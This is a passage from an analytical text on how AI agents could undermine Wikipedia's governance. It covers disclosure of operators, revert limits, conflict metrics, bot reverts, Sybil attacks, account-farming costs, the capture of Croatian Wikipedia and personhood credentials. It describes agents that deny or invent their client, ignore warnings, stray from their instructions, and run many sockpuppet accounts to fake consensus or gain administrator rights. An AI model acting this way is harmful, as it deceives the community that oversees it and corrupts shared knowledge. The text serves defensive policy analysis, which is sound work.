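The paid-editing terms apply to an AI agent only through the people who run it. A firm that a client pays for edits still has to disclose the client if an agent makes them. But many agents have no client. TomWikiAssist's operator let it choose its own articles, and no customer is known to have ordered the edits that OpenAI's agents made on DseWiki. Such operators, like the professor whose university only encourages contributions, would have nothing to disclose under a rule about payment for particular edits, even though someone is responsible for the agent.

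An agent always acts for someone, if only its operator, but it may not be able to say who. Suppose a government hires a public relations firm, the firm hires a middleman, and the middleman tells an agent to "add context" to a section on labor conditions. If an editor asks who its client is, the agent might truthfully answer that it knows of none. It might also make up an answer, or follow an instruction to deny having a client. An agent's statement about its client is therefore poor evidence, and the operator should make the disclosure and be held responsible for it.

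The operator could disclose three different things:

| Disclosure | How it helps editors | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Client | They can look for missing criticism and flattering changes | A middleman may conceal the client, and some agents have none |
| Operator | They can contact someone able to stop the agent | The operator's name may reveal nothing about who benefits |
| Instructions | They can compare the agent's edits with its stated task | The operator may publish a false or incomplete version |

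An AI editor should at least name its operator, as approved bots already do. Without a named operator, no one has to correct a false statement about the client or the instructions. The client's name is most useful for spotting subtle omissions, as it is with human editors.

Publishing an agent's instructions would be new. A public relations employee's briefing is private and partly unspoken, but an agent's instructions are text that its operator can copy to a user page. If the published instructions are to update population figures from a census and the agent removes a passage about a lawsuit, an editor can see at once that something is wrong. This may happen even when the operator is honest, because an agent may depart from its instructions, as OpenAI's agents did. The published text may also be false, and usually only the operator or the company that provides the model could check it. Publication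 would therefore help editors supervise cooperative operators much more than it would expose dishonest ones.

### When a client no longer needs writers

Hidden paid editing has usually required staff, and staff leave evidence. Wiki-PR used the same websites for many clients, Orangemoody's accounts edited in similar ways, and former Portland employees talked to reporters. A client with AI agents could do without a paid-editing firm, because one employee could have the agents monitor the company's article, draft small changes and save each from a different account.

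Investigators would then lose the connections between clients, because the agents would work for only one client. They would also lose most of their witnesses, since there would be no dissatisfied customers and perhaps one employee who knew about the editing. Dentists and other small clients who would never pay a firm thousands of dollars might pay a few dollars for an agent, so editors could face many more cases with less evidence in each.

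Some clients will still carelessly leave an agent's instructions in the text or run every account from the office network. If many of them buy the same "reputation agent", its editing patterns and the sources it cites most often could connect them, as Wiki-PR's websites did. A client who acts alone also has no middleman to take the blame. In the calculation above, discovery becomes less likely, but the company that benefits bears more of the loss.

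The article would still contain evidence. *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (2026) includes a test case in which an account affiliated with a drug company changes a sourced antitrust fine into a "negotiated agreement". The new sentence reads well, and the decisive clue is the editor's affiliation, which the article doesn't show. If nobody has disclosed that affiliation, a reviewer can still open the source and see that it reports a fine. To catch an omission, the reviewer has to compare the whole article with independent coverage of the company. This comparison works no matter how many accounts the client used, but it takes far longer than checking a single edit.

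## Edit wars: revert limits, page protection and arbitration

A reviewer who finds that someone has described a fine as a "negotiated agreement" can restore the old sentence with one click, but the other editor can undo that just as easily, so neither side gains an advantage. Wikipedia responds to these edit wars with increasingly strict measures, from a limit on reverts to bans from a whole subject.

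### From three reverts to a topic ban

Wikipedia's edit warring policy forbids a person from making more than three reverts on a single page within 24 hours. Any edit that undoes another editor's work, in whole or in part, counts as a revert. In an example from Wikipedia's *Tip of the day/July 8*, an editor who reverts one paragraph twice and another twice has made four reverts. Administrators commonly block first offenders for 24 hours, and being right about the content is no excuse. A fourth revert made a few minutes after the 24 hours end usually counts as edit warring too.

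The limit doesn't apply to reverts of obvious vandalism, clear copyright violations, poorly sourced contentious claims about living people, or edits by banned users. Without these exceptions, a patroller would have to leave a persistent vandal's fourth edit in place. But a slanted rewrite isn't vandalism, so an editor who keeps reverting one can reach the limit.

The rule ends fast fights while letting other editors keep working, but it doesn't favor the better text. Suppose Ann adds a sentence, Ben removes it, and they continue until each has made three reverts. Ann's first edit wasn't a revert, so she makes the last revert and her sentence stays. The policy suggests that Ben leave any further revert to other editors, who may independently agree with him. This works if the article has other careful readers, but it also means that the side with more people tends to win.

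On contentious topics, arbitrators and administrators can lower the limit to one revert. Ann and Ben's fight then ends after two reverts instead of six, although Ann's sentence still stays in the article. Administrators can prevent this with a restriction that Wikipedia's contentious topics page calls "consensus required", which stops Ann from restoring the sentence until a discussion supports it. A one-revert limit burdens bystanders more, because a careful editor can undo only one questionable change to the page each day, and newcomers may break a limit they have never heard of. The limit can later be removed, as Wikipedia's general sanctions page records for abortion articles.

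Page protection suits edit wars with too many participants to restrict one by one. Under Wikipedia's protection policy, an administrator can fully protect an article so that only administrators can edit it, and only to make uncontroversial changes or changes with clear consensus. This stops the edit war immediately, but anyone else who wants to correct something as small as a date has to post a request on the talk page. The administrator must also choose between the current version and one from before the edit war, and either choice may look like a reward for one side.

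Of the weaker levels of protection, semi-protection excludes unregistered users and very new accounts, while a stricter level requires an account to be 30 days old and have 500 edits. The stricter level applied to more than 14,000 pages in December 2025. Administrators aren't supposed to use either level to help established editors win an ordinary dispute with newcomers. Protection can give editors room to agree. In July 2022, they fought over the definition of a recession, and right-wing commentators accused them of following the Biden administration's interpretation. According to Wikipedia's list of edit wars, editors reached an agreement after the page was closed to new users, and the revised article explained how scholarly and everyday definitions vary.

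Lasting effects like this seem to be uncommon. *Conflict and Computation on Wikipedia* (DeDeo, 2015) studied 62 of the most edited articles and found that they alternated between periods with more and fewer reverts, which lasted about six months on average. Administrators tightened or loosened protection 1,545 times, but only 136 changes (8.8%) came within ten edits of a shift between the two kinds of period, compared with 2.3% expected by chance. Protection may still stop individual edit wars, which DeDeo's method doesn't isolate. Much of the reverting in high-revert periods repaired vandalism or rejected new proposals, while long strings of back-and-forth reverts were more typical of low-revert periods.

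Editors can also bring in people with no stake in the dispute by asking for a third opinion, inviting the wider community to comment, or having a volunteer mediate. If the reverts continue, anyone can report them on the edit warring noticeboard, where an administrator looks at the conduct of all sides and decides whether to warn or block anyone. These steps leave the article open to everyone else, but they take time from the volunteers who read the arguments.

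The Arbitration Committee handles disputes that these measures don't resolve. In January 2025, it closed a case about articles on Israel and the Palestinians by banning eight editors from the topic indefinitely, as Jewish Journal's *Wikipedia’s Supreme Court Topic Bans 8 Editors from Israel-Palestine Area* (2025) reported. The Forward's *Edit wars over Israel spur rare ban of 8 Wikipedia editors* explains that the committee judged conduct, not content. The misconduct included repeatedly overriding other editors' revisions, insulting people and misrepresenting sources. A topic ban lets someone keep editing other articles, but the articles on the banned topic lose that person's knowledge.

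The same case created a milder sanction. *Palestine-Israel articles 5 has closed* (Bri, 2025) describes a rule that, in any 30 days, no more than a third of a sanctioned editor's edits to articles, drafts and the related talk pages may be within the topic. Someone who wants to make 100 edits about the conflict must therefore make at least 200 on other topics, which an AI agent could do in an afternoon by correcting spelling mistakes.

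Removing the worst-behaved editors may not be enough to calm an article. DeDeo checked whether high-revert periods began when users with unusually many blocks for their number of edits were dominating the page. This was true of 212 periods, close to the 208 expected by chance.

### Sixty reverts against three

The three-revert rule applies to people, not accounts, so someone with 20 accounts may still make only three reverts a day on a page. But administrators can enforce this only if they know that one person controls the accounts. Until then, that person can make 60 reverts a day, while an opponent with one account can make only three. A one-revert rule lowers these numbers to 20 and one, but the ratio stays the same.

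An editor may suspect an opponent of using sockpuppets without being able to prove it. The revert limit exempts reverts of a blocked user's sockpuppets, but an editor who relies on this exemption and is wrong may be blocked. Enforcing the limit therefore depends on a sockpuppet investigation, which can take weeks even though each revert takes seconds.

Hiding their identity has not usually been enough for human editors to win edit wars. *Are anonymity-seekers just like everybody else?* (2019) examined 1,577 reverts by people using Tor, a network that conceals where a connection comes from. It found 30 breaches of the three-revert rule, involving 180 reverts. Other editors let fewer than a third of the Tor users' reverts stand. An anonymous person acted alone against everyone else watching the page, but an operator with AI agents can outnumber them.

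It is worth asking who should share the allowance. The table compares four ways of applying a limit of three reverts a day when one operator runs 20 accounts that nobody has linked:

| Who shares the three reverts | The operator's reverts | A lone opponent's reverts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each account (today's rule in practice) | 60 | 3 | More accounts bring more reverts |
| Each operator (today's rule in principle) | 3, if editors can link the accounts | 3 | Somebody must first prove the link |
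| Each side of the dispute | 3 | 3 | An opponent can pose as an ally and use up a side's reverts |
| Everyone on the page | 3 in total, shared with the opponent | 3 in total, shared with the operator | Anyone can use up the reverts to freeze the text |

A limit per operator is the fairest of these options when operators are known, and it would work well for declared agents. But it would not stop 20 operators who don't know each other from running agents on the same model that all object to the same sentence. Each operator would be allowed three reverts, so the agents could still make 60 in total without breaking the rule.

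A limit per side would stop both groups because it counts every revert toward the same version, whoever makes it. But it would also penalize real agreement. If four unconnected editors each remove a false claim once, this counts as a sign of consensus under the current policy, while a limit per side would forbid the fourth removal. Someone would also have to decide which side each edit supports, which is difficult when editors propose five different wordings.

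A revert limit per page can be enforced without judging who the editors are or which side they are on, but small details, such as the exact number allowed, would decide who wins. If a page allows three reverts in total and Ann adds a sentence, Ben can remove it, Ann can restore it, and Ben can remove it again, which leaves the old text in place. If the page allowed four, Ann could restore her sentence once more and it would stay. An operator could also freeze a page by staging a fight between its own accounts, and repeat this on hundreds of pages a day.

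Revert limits are most likely to work against unlinked accounts if they apply to each disputed passage. After a few reverts, the software could restore the wording from before the dispute and lock that passage until editors reached consensus or an administrator stepped in. Vandalism repairs would have to remain exempt. Uninvolved editors could still edit the rest of the article, which they can't do under full protection. But an operator who wanted to keep a new lawsuit out of a client's article could delay its addition by starting an edit war. The dispute would also move to the talk page, where one operator can use 20 accounts to pose as 20 people.

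### A measure of controversy

The software doesn't detect breaches of the three-revert rule, so somebody has to notice a fight and report it. Researchers have tried to find fights automatically. The best-known measure comes from Yasseri, Sumi and colleagues (2012), in *Dynamics of conflicts in Wikipedia*, who wanted one that would separate real disputes from the routine repair of vandalism in any language:

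*M* = *E* × Σ min(*N*ᵈ, *N*ʳ)

The sum runs over pairs of editors who have reverted each other. For each pair, *N*ᵈ and *N*ʳ are the numbers of edits that the reverted editor and the reverting editor have made to that article, and the smaller number is added to the sum. Vandals rarely last long enough to make many edits, so a fight between a vandal and a patroller adds little. Yasseri and colleagues leave out the pair with the largest value to exclude private feuds between two people. They then multiply the sum by *E*, the number of editors involved in these mutual reverts.

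Suppose Ann has made 300 edits to an article and Cleo 120, and they disagree with Ben, who has made 200, and Dan, who has made 90. Each editor has exchanged reverts with both opponents:

| Pair | Smaller number of edits |
|---|---|
| Ann and Ben | 200 (left out as the largest) |
| Cleo and Ben | 120 |
| Ann and Dan | 90 |
| Cleo and Dan | 90 |

The three remaining numbers add up to 300, so with four editors, *M* is 1,200. After comparing the scores with people's judgments, Yasseri and colleagues treated articles above about 1,000 as controversial. In January 2010, about 12,000 of English Wikipedia's 3.2 million articles scored above that threshold, and fewer than 100 scored above a million.

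Suppose that two operators fight over one sentence. Each has 20 new accounts and uses each account once. The first account adds the sentence, the second removes it, the third restores it, and so on through 39 reverts. Two accounts can revert each other only if one of them edits twice. None does, so *M* is zero, even though readers have seen the sentence appear and disappear all day. If the operators reused their accounts, the score could rise quickly, because *E* would be large.

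The formula suits human edit wars. Yasseri and colleagues found that for many articles, five pairs of editors accounted for more than half of the score. The exceptions were articles that never reached consensus, where newcomers kept replacing editors who left. AI agents could give any article a steady supply of newcomers. *The dynamic nature of conflict in Wikipedia* (2014) proposes a different measure, meant to distinguish conflict from collaboration more clearly, but it also relies on mutual reverts.

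Counting all the reverts on a page would reveal the 40 accounts, but it would also flag many pages where patrollers are just removing insults. The count would still miss reworded reverts, because Yasseri and colleagues' software detects a revert only when the whole page returns to exactly the same text as before. A person in a hurry usually restores the old version with one click, but an agent can easily phrase the same claim differently each time, which still breaks Wikipedia's rule.

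### When bots revert bots

A high count of reverts can also be mistaken for a fight. In *Even good bots fight*, Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2017) studied how bots undid each other's edits in 13 language editions from 2001 to 2010. On English Wikipedia, the average bot reverted other bots 105 times over the ten years, while the average human editor reverted other humans three times. Bots responded more slowly than people, typically after about a month, but were more likely to revert each other in turn. Tsvetkova and colleagues concluded that even well-meaning bots could end up in "continuous disagreement", and blamed the lack of formal coordination between bot owners.

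Tsvetkova and colleagues also reported facts that weaken the comparison. Bots edit far more than people do, and a smaller share of their edits were reverts. Most of the supposed fights involved bots that maintained links between language editions. Wikipedia moved those links to a central database in 2013, so they believed the conflict had since ended.

Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, questioned whether bots that appeared to be fighting were really in conflict. One alleged fight involved two bots, Xqbot and DarknessBot, and a page that forwards readers to the article on relations between Japan and the United States. In February 2009, an editor changed the spacing around the dash in the article's title, and Xqbot updated the forwarding page. Seven months later, another editor changed the title back, and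 DarknessBot updated the page again. This restored the earlier text, so it looked like a revert in the data, but both bots were running the same code to keep up with title changes, and only the editors disagreed.

The largest apparent attack by one bot on others was planned maintenance. In March 2013, a bot called Addbot undid 146,614 edits by other bots in 20 days because it was removing old language links, with the community's approval, after the links had moved to a central database.

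Geiger and Halfaker then classified bots' reverts of other bots in seven language editions up to 2016, using the short summaries that bots attach to their edits and checking samples by hand. Of about 562,000 such reverts in articles, 94% were not reverted in return. Almost 96% of the 562,000 fixed forwarding pages or language links. They estimated that about 0.5%, and at most 4%, were real conflicts.

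Both researchers had long edited Wikipedia and worked for the Wikimedia Foundation, so they may have been inclined to think well of its bots. But they published their code and samples, and Tsvetkova and colleagues' own account of the language links also supports the reply, which is more convincing about what the reverts meant.

Some of the fights between bots were real. Mathbot, which maintained lists of mathematics topics, wrote its links in a long form that FrescoBot kept shortening. They reverted each other 41 times between April 2010 and October 2012 before anybody noticed, and Mathbot's developer fixed the problem once someone raised it. In July 2016, a bug made CyberBot II delete parts of references it was supposed to repair, while labeling these edits in its summaries as rescuing sources. AnomieBOT restored the deleted parts, and the two bots made 396 reverts on 15 pages before CyberBot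 II's developer switched it off.

Geiger and Halfaker could tell maintenance from conflict because approved bots leave a record of what they are supposed to do. An undeclared AI agent has no such record. It can write a different, plausible summary for every edit, and the summary may be wrong even if nobody intended to deceive, as CyberBot II's was. When two agents undo each other's work, their operators may disagree, an agent may have misunderstood an instruction, or both agents may be trying to follow a style rule that has changed. An investigator can use the logs to find these reverts, but would need the agents' instructions or a reply from an operator to explain them.

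### Warnings and cooling off

Much of Wikipedia's approach to edit wars assumes that people calm down or get tired. *Group Minds and the Case of Wikipedia* (2014) found that on 62 heavily edited pages, a revert became less likely with each edit that passed without one. The decline roughly followed a square root, so after three edits without a revert, the next edit was about half as likely to be a revert as one made immediately after the last revert. This is consistent with editors calming down, although they may also have stopped because they had settled the argument.

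Yasseri and colleagues found that talk page debates rarely ended on their merits. Usually an outsider intervened, one side clearly outnumbered the other, or people were exhausted. AI agents don't become exhausted, and enough of them can join a debate to outnumber the other side. Outside intervention, the scarcest of the three, would then have to settle more of the disputes.

A warning influences a person because it is a sign that others are watching and that a block may follow. It can still influence an agent, but only if the agent opens its talk page and its instructions or training lead it to comply. The suspected agent HermeneuticMind ignored its warnings. An agent that starts each session with no memory of the last one may also repeat an edit it had agreed to stop making.

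Exact rules may work better on agents than appeals to calm down. A developer can tell an agent to count its reverts and stop at one, and the agent may keep to this more reliably than an angry person would. But an agent ordered to defend a sentence could just as reliably make exactly three reverts every day for a year. The edit warring policy allows administrators to block it anyway, since an editor can wage an edit war without exceeding the limit. Somebody first has to notice the pattern, which stretches over weeks.

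A 24-hour block does little to change an agent's behavior, because the agent loses nothing by waiting and may return with the same instructions. The delay is useful mainly because it gives the operator a day to notice the problem and other editors a day to agree on the wording. If an administrator has also imposed a consensus requirement, even one revert to the old sentence then breaks a rule, whichever account the operator uses.

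## Faked majorities and the cost of a new account

A consensus requirement stops the reverting and sends both sides to the talk page. An operator may still win there by using multiple accounts to pose as several people.

### How a discussion ends

Small disputes end when one side gives way. In larger ones, such as a proposal to delete an article, an uninvolved editor called the closer reads the discussion and announces the result. The closer looks for consensus, so arguments matter more than votes. According to Wikipedia's advice on closing discussions, the number of editors on each side counts for something but can't decide the result alone.

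Simple vote-stacking achieves little. Suppose editors are discussing whether to delete an article about a small software company. Ten new accounts write that the company is important. Two experienced editors show that the article's sources are all press releases, which don't count as the independent coverage an article needs. The closer can still delete the article, because the ten gave no reason that policy recognizes. On Wikimedia Commons, Wikimedia's media library, closers may also discount the votes of people who have made only a few contributions, according to *Polling is not a substitute for discussion*.

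Numbers matter more when the arguments are about equally good. In *Closing AFDs*, an essay on closing deletion discussions, the editor Spartaz calls it foolish to let one well-argued vote beat ten equally well-argued ones because the closer slightly prefers that one. Wikipedia's page on the wisdom of the crowd goes further and advises closers to trust the count more as more editors take part, since a stronger argument should persuade more of them.

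This reasoning only works if the editors judge independently. If 101 editors decide separately and each has a 60% chance of choosing the better option, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If one operator chooses for all 101 accounts, the chance is still 60%, or lower if the operator has a reason to prefer the worse option.

AI agents could supply the arguments the closer requires. In the software company's case, one account might find a short magazine review, another might argue that an industry prize shows the company's importance, and a third might offer to rewrite the article without the press releases. The closer can't dismiss these as empty votes. The two editors on the other side have to check every source and answer every point, which may take an evening, while the agents can write more in minutes.

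Closers could ignore the number of accounts and consider only the distinct arguments, since a good argument is just as good when an agent makes it. This would remove the advantage of extra accounts in disputes about facts, such as whether the magazine reviewed the company's product. It would help less with questions of judgment, such as how much of a politician's biography to devote to a scandal, because policy allows several answers and the closer has little basis for choosing except how many editors prefer each. The closer would also have to read everything, and an operator's agents can supply every argument for one side and none for the other.

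Wikipedia's co-founder Larry Sanger objects in *On genuine neutrality versus enforced consensus* that closers choose a winning view instead of seeking a compromise. Where that is true, an operator gains more from a faked majority, because the other side may get nothing.

### Recruiting supporters

Editors can also skew a discussion by recruiting real people who agree with them. Wikipedia's guideline on canvassing lets editors tell others about a discussion only if the notices are few, neutral and public, and are sent without regard to the recipients' opinions.

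Wikipedia's policy on multiple accounts covers friends who join just to support someone. If a new editor repeats another person's behavior in the same dispute and seems to have come only for that purpose, administrators can apply the same sanctions to both. They don't need to prove that one person controls both accounts, so this rule suits AI agents better than the rule against sockpuppets does. It could cover twenty agents whose operators have never met but copied the same instructions from a forum. However, newcomers who make the same complaint because they read the same news story can look just like recruits.

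Both rules work best when recruiters leave traces. A person who canvasses has to contact other people, any of whom may report the message, but an operator can start a hundred agents without contacting anyone. The agents can also avoid looking like recruits by editing other articles for a month first.

### Why no test can rule out fake identities

In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), the Microsoft researcher John Douceur explained why, without a trusted authority on identity, no test can reliably distinguish twenty people from one operator with twenty accounts.

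Douceur wrote about computers on a network, but his reasoning applies wherever participants know one another only through messages. Each honest participant uses one identity, while a dishonest one tries to use several. On Wikipedia, the participants are operators and the identities are accounts. Without an authority, a participant can decide whether to accept a new identity only by testing it or by trusting the identities that vouch for it.

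Two newcomers can prove that they are separate only by doing something that one participant couldn't do alone. For example, both might have to solve a hard computing puzzle in the same minute. The puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest honest participant, so a dishonest one with 500 times as much computing power can solve 500 in that minute and present 500 identities. More generally, someone with *ρ* times the resources of the weakest participant can present at least *ρ* identities.

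That limit holds only if everybody takes the test at the same time. Otherwise, a participant can use one computer to solve puzzles under one name after another, indefinitely. To prevent this, Douceur considered making each identity store a large file and repeatedly asking for pieces of it. But honest participants would then have to give up most of their storage for as long as they belonged to the system.

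Vouching brings further problems. If a newcomer needs *q* existing identities to vouch for it, dishonest participants who have *q* identities can use them to vouch for as many others as they like. Even one participant with no extra resources can get multiple identities accepted if honest participants test newcomers at different times. It presents one identity to a group of *q* participants, then a different identity to the next group. With 1,000 honest participants and *q* set at 50, it can get 20 identities accepted.

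Ruling out Sybil attacks without an authority would therefore require that all participants have nearly equal resources, that they all test every identity simultaneously, and that vouchers outnumber the dishonest participants in the whole system. Douceur thought these conditions unrealistic for any large system. They are certainly unrealistic for Wikipedia, where people join whenever they like and an operator with AI agents can do far more work than a volunteer.

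Editors can still catch careless Sybil attackers by their habits and connections, as sockpuppet investigators do. Douceur's result is only that they can't be sure of catching a careful one.

Douceur also warned that a system may depend on an authority without its designers noticing. A system that treats different network addresses as different participants, for example, relies on whoever assigns the addresses. English Wikipedia's limit on temporary accounts per address has this weakness, because operators can rent addresses.

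*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* agrees that only trusted certification could eliminate these attacks, but notes that Douceur gave no way to ensure each participant gets only one certificate. In practice, someone has to check this by hand or in person, and the certifying authority must also cancel lost and stolen certificates.

### Why communities distrust newcomers

Even without an authority, a community can make a new identity less useful than an old one. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, calculated what this costs. In their model, players meet in random pairs, and each decides whether to cooperate or cheat. They can see what the other player's current name has done before, but not who is behind it. A player's payoff depends on both choices:

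| Player's choice | If the other cooperates | If the other cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1 | −1 |
| Cheat | 2 | 0 |

If names are permanent, the players can cooperate with everyone except those who misbehaved in the previous round, so a player gains nothing overall by cheating. But if changing names is free, a player can cheat, collect 2 instead of 1, and return under a new name to be trusted again.

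The players could threaten to stop cooperating forever as soon as anybody cheats. In theory this would deter everyone, but in a large group somebody will soon press the wrong key or cheat for fun, and cooperation will end.

A better solution is for established players to sometimes cheat newcomers, who have to cooperate anyway. When that happens, the newcomer gets −1 and the established player gets 2, so nobody wants to give up a good name and start again. If newcomers replace a tenth of the players each round, established players need to cheat in about 58% of their meetings with newcomers for this to work. The average payoff falls from 1 to about 0.95.

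Friedman and Resnick proved that no other stable arrangement does much better in a large group whose members occasionally make mistakes. Any stable arrangement must leave established players enough better off than newcomers that they wouldn't gain by cheating and coming back under a new name. Dues create this gap with the least waste because they transfer part of the newcomer's loss to somebody else. When an established player cheats a cooperating newcomer, the pair still gets 1 in total, whereas they would get nothing if both cheated.

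A community is therefore rational to distrust newcomers even if nearly all of them are honest, and much of the burden falls on the honest ones. On Wikipedia, newcomers face closer scrutiny and can't edit locked articles. But the model assumes that everybody can see who cheated. An AI agent that adds a subtle falsehood may keep its good reputation, in which case restrictions on newcomers won't deter it.

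Friedman and Resnick also considered charging a fee for each name. A fee needn't be wasteful, since somebody else can use the money, but one high enough to deter the rich from cheating may keep the poor out. Wikipedia charges no money, but the work it requires before an account counts as established acts like a fee, and AI agents have made that work much easier for some people than for others.

### What an established account costs

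English Wikipedia automatically gives accounts more rights at two thresholds:

| Status | Requirement | Main rights |
|---|---|---|
| Autoconfirmed | 4 days and 10 edits | Create articles directly, rename pages, edit semi-protected pages |
| Extended confirmed | 30 days and 500 edits | Edit pages under the stricter protection used for some contested topics |

To estimate the cost, suppose again that a person spends two minutes on each small edit and their time is worth $15 an hour, while an agent uses two cents' worth of computing per edit. The two-cent figure is a guess and leaves out expenses such as rented network addresses.

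| Accounts | Cost to a person | Cost with agents |
|---|---|---|
| One autoconfirmed | 20 minutes, or $5 | $0.20 |
| One extended confirmed | 17 hours, or $250 | $10 |
| 100 extended confirmed | 1,667 hours, or $25,000 | $1,000 |

Even if agents cost five times this much, they would still do the work for a fifth of what a person's time costs. Raising the requirement to 2,000 edits would add $750 to the cost of each account for a person but only $30 for an agent, so it would keep out many more newcomers than operators.

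The waiting time is the same for people and agents, but it doesn't grow with the number of accounts. If an operator registers 100 accounts today, all of them will be 30 days old in 30 days, whereas waiting 30 days for each account in turn would take more than eight years.

A person can also register 100 accounts in one day, but then has to make 50,000 edits in a month. That takes about 56 hours of work per day, which is full-time work for seven people with no days off. Agents would have to make about 17 edits per account per day, which looks like the work of an enthusiastic beginner.

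Waiting also does little to slow an operator who plans ahead to replace blocked accounts. An operator who expects to lose two established accounts a day can keep 60 in preparation, so that two more reach the threshold every day. Douceur's point about tests taken at different times applies here, because an account normally keeps its status after it has passed, and the operator can use the same agents and computers to prepare the next one.

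The wait is still useful against people who act on impulse. Someone who decides this morning to rewrite a protected article about today's news can't do it with a new account until next month. It also gives patrollers time to notice odd behavior, and administrators can take extended confirmed status away from an account that earned it through pointless edits. But if all 500 edits are useful, they have no reason to do so. (Wikipedia would at least have gained 50,000 useful edits from the 100 accounts.)

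The 183 accounts that promoted an obscure composer used the same method on a smaller scale, with some unrelated edits each.

### How Croatian Wikipedia was captured

A group does not need to fake a majority if it controls the positions from which other editors could stop it. Between about 2011 and 2020, a small group of administrators ran Croatian Wikipedia and filled it with far-right propaganda. Its article on Jasenovac, a concentration and extermination camp run by Croatia's fascist regime during the Second World War, called it a "collection and labor camp".

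In June 2021, the Wikimedia Foundation published an assessment by an anonymous outside expert. According to The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas*, the assessment concluded that the group appeared to consist of "real-life friends, ideological sympathisers, and political allies". The members were real people, but they also used sockpuppets. *Croatian Wikipedia* (Smallbones, 2021) names the administrator Kubura as the group's leader and quotes another editor's remark that Kubura had an "army of socks".

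Kharazian, Starbird and Hill (2024), in *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community*, interviewed 15 people to find out how the group had kept control. Five were or had been Croatian Wikipedia editors and four edited Serbian Wikipedia. Their accounts show that the group had disabled nearly every check:

- **Elections.** The group used sockpuppets to rig votes for administrators. For a time, one of its leaders was practically the only active bureaucrat, the kind of user who can grant or remove administrators' powers.
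- **CheckUser.** A leader installed two friendly CheckUsers. One of them later fabricated data to clear that leader of abuse, according to a steward (a volunteer with powers across all Wikimedia projects).
- **Rules for administrators.** Croatian Wikipedia had no written procedure for removing an administrator and no policy on blocking. One administrator blocked an editor who had complained about far-right bias, citing a rule against hate speech.
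- **Open discussion.** The group settled its position in private chats and then presented it on the wiki as agreed.

Critics also appealed to the wider Wikimedia community. Smallbones dates editors' complaints about Croatian Wikipedia to around 2007 and press reports to 2010. The assessment found that public requests for comment on Meta, where editors from all the projects discuss shared problems, had failed to fix the wiki. Other communities had no good way to overrule a wiki whose own administrators were the problem.

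Volunteers eventually removed many of the administrators. Kubura was banned from all Wikimedia projects in November 2020. Smallbones says editors from across the projects imposed the ban after a public discussion, but The Record credits the Foundation. The Foundation's expert began work in February 2021, so the assessment did more to explain the capture than to end it.

The expert recommended that Croatian editors rebuild their local rules with outside help, choose administrators jointly with the related Serbian, Bosnian and Serbo-Croatian editions, and consider merging with them. Dividing closely related languages among four separate communities had let editors sort themselves by political opinion. Jan Eissfeldt, the Foundation's head of trust and safety, told Smallbones that the Foundation had not adequately understood the risks of this division.

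Conditions improved after the group lost power. One editor told Kharazian and colleagues, "You can actually work now on Croatian Wikipedia." The wiki had basic rules for administrators by July 2022, but its editors were still discussing a blocking policy in October.

The division of the languages can't fully explain the capture of Croatian Wikipedia, because Serbian Wikipedia came out of the same division and wasn't captured. Kharazian and colleagues found that both had large audiences and attracted nationalists, but Serbian Wikipedia had recruited administrators more openly and written clearer limits on their power. To vote in its administrator elections, an account had to be at least three months old and have enough recent edits. With only one captured wiki and one close comparison, the interviews can't show how much each difference mattered.

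One of Serbian Wikipedia's founders recalled that it made people administrators after one month of editing and bureaucrats after two. This brought in people with opposing political views, who could watch one another. The same policy would be risky today, because an operator could have many AI agents each edit for a month and acquire a group of administrators who always agreed. Smaller wikis would be especially vulnerable. Croatian Wikipedia averaged about 180 active editors a month from 2016, so adding 50 agents would have made them more than a fifth of the total.

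An open system therefore needs some assurance that newcomers are independent of one another. The rule on recent edits helps a little, because an operator has to keep all the accounts active during the same period rather than prepare them one at a time. This is closer to the simultaneous test Douceur described, but agents can still meet the requirement much more easily than people can.

### Proving that an account belongs to one person

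Friedman and Resnick proposed an authority that would give each person one identity per community without learning which identity it was. They explained the method with an envelope and carbon paper:

1. A person writes a new pseudonym on a letter, seals it in an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper, and signs the outside with their real name.
2. The authority checks that this person hasn't already received an identity for the community. It then signs the envelope, and the carbon paper copies its signature onto the letter.
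3. The person opens the envelope and shows the signed letter to the community.

The community can see that the authority approved the pseudonym, even though the authority never saw it. Cryptography can do the same with numbers. If a new pseudonym appears just after the authority signs an envelope, the authority might still guess whose it is, so people should wait a random time before using theirs.

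*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar system to deal with AI-powered deception. A personhood credential is a digital certificate that lets someone prove to a website that they are a real person without revealing who they are. A government could issue one to every holder of a tax number, for instance, but private organizations could issue them too.

The user gives the website a zero-knowledge proof, which proves a statement cryptographically without revealing anything else. Each website receives a different pseudonym for the user, which it can use to limit them to one account and keep them out after a ban. Under the proposal, the issuer and the websites couldn't connect the person's activity across sites even if they shared their records.

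Wikipedia could let everyone keep editing as they do now but require a credential to vote in elections or take part in some contested discussions. An operator with 100 accounts and one credential would then count as one participant in those votes and discussions.

The limit would be looser in practice, because Adler and colleagues want several competing issuers so that none becomes too powerful. If Wikipedia accepted five issuers, one person could obtain five credentials, and an operator would need 20 cooperative people to fake a crowd of 100. Recruiting 20 people is much harder than starting 100 agents, but possible. Wiki-PR claimed to pay hundreds of real people. Adler and colleagues expect some people to sell or lend their credentials, and suggest making credentials expire or having issuers regularly check who holds them.

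A credential also doesn't show who is typing, because a real person can get an account and hand it to an AI agent. Adler and colleagues accept this and argue that credentials help by limiting the scale of deception. They also suggest using credentials to show that several agents work for the same person, without naming that person.

The proposal depends on AI being unable to appear in person or forge strong cryptography. The assumption about cryptography dates from 2024, and any site that adopted credentials would have to be ready to replace the underlying algorithms.

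Privacy is a serious concern for Wikipedia because some people edit under governments that punish dissent. An editor who gets a credential from a government office may not believe it is untraceable, even if it is. Adler and colleagues recommend that issuers store as little information as possible, submit to audits and publish parts of their software, and that people be able to choose an issuer they trust. These measures would reduce the danger but might not persuade a frightened editor. Adler and colleagues also acknowledge that websites can track people in other ways, and that a dishonest site could trick users into uploading identity documents by claiming that their credentials need renewal.

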